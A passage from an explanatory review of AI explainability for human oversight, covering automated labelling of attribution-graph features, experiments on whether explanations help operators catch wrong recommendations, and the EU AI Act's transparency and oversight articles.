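Vanbrabant and colleagues let the developer decide which parts of the system to show. That keeps the diagram short, but if the developer leaves out the block that overrides results, neither the user nor the language model can detect that it changed a result. They present an architecture and a prototype but do not test whether users understand the system better or make better decisions.

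An operator also has to know that there is something to ask. The owner of the coffee robot notices that no coffee has arrived, but the Asiana crew thought the speed was under control and had no reason to ask about it until it was too late. Question-and-answer systems therefore need displays or alerts that show operators when the automation is doing something they do not expect.

### Graph viewers

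Specialists can explore attribution graphs on websites such as Neuronpedia, where they group features by hand. Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping:

1. Take the features in a graph, such as the one for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".
2. Have a language model write a few similar prompts about the concepts involved, such as Texas and Austin.
3. Record where each feature is active in these prompts.
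4. Use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name. A feature that always responds to the word "Texas" becomes part of "Texas". One that is active just before the word "capital" becomes part of "say capital".
5. Merge features with the same role and name into one node.

For the Dallas prompt, the rules grouped 458 of the 1,182 features into eight labelled nodes and left out the other 724. The graph's completeness score was 0.83 and its replacement score was 0.53, so features outside the eight nodes supplied a good deal of the influence. A version grouped by hand, with 21 features in five nodes, scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

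To check the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the nodes for one answer and strengthened those for another. If the labels are right, the model should switch to the second answer.

| Type of question | Pairs tested | Switched, using labelled nodes | Switched, using random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
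| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels are clearly related to how the model answers, but the method worked poorly for painters. The percentages also count a success if any of several combinations of nodes worked, at a strength found by automated search, though the random features had the same advantage.

Grouping solves part of the size problem, since a person can read eight nodes in a minute. The viewer still shows only one token and leaves the frozen attention patterns unexplained. A specialist investigating a strange answer can accept these limits and look further, but an operator who has to approve the answer now may mistake the eight nodes for the whole explanation.

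### Do explanations improve decisions?

Operators make mistakes with an automated system by accepting its output when it is wrong or overriding it when it is right. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust. If the system is unreliable, a good explanation should make people trust it less.

Explanations can increase operators' trust in a system while making their decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 80 recommendations, of which 50 are right and 30 are wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 50%. The number of recommendations they accept rises from 49 to 60, but the number they correctly accept or reject falls from 61 to 60.

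| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40 | 9 | 49 | 61 |
| With explanations | 45 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

The operators in the second row might well report more trust in the system on a questionnaire, although they make one more wrong decision. An experiment therefore has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them the participants reject.

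Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested how explanations affect operators' choices in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants managed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a program recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant used three displays. One showed the basic plan, another added the reasons for it, and the third also added predictions and uncertainty. With each display, the first plan was wrong in three of eight missions. Participants chose better when the display gave more of this information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

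The result is encouraging, and it goes against the expectation that more information means more work. In a later summary of simulation experiments from two projects, Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance consistently improved with transparency and that operators found transparent agents more trustworthy. However, choosing between two plans is easier than supervising a machine that is usually right and noticing when something changes. The participants in these missions knew they had a decision to make, while the Asiana crew did not.

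Other experiments found that transparency can make a model's errors harder to correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw how it calculated its answer while others saw only the answer. Across the experiments, the 3,800 participants could more easily predict the output of a transparent model that used two facts. But they didn't follow its good advice more closely, and those who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might do better, but operators most need to step in when a case is rare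 and unusual.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether people and an AI system could do better together than either could alone. People judged reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Explanations didn't improve the joint results any more than showing the system's confidence did, and they made people more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was right.

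Many explanations may not help people catch an AI's mistakes because they are as hard to check as the answer itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) tested this with 731 people and a series of mazes. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. For an operator, "the path is blocked by a chair" is a better explanation than a list of how much each sensor reading influenced the decision, because the operator can look for the chair.

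Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs, but liked the designs less. Such designs suit a doctor reading a scan better than a pilot 500 feet above the ground, who has less time to think.

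### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Three of its articles concern explanation and oversight:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As appropriate to the system, they must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
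- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes certain significant decisions about them using a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Organisations therefore need to check the amended timetable for their type of system.

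Aircraft and cars come under separate EU safety laws, so the Act's oversight articles don't apply to them directly. For the systems it does cover, the Act requires enough understanding for oversight, but not a component-level account of every action.
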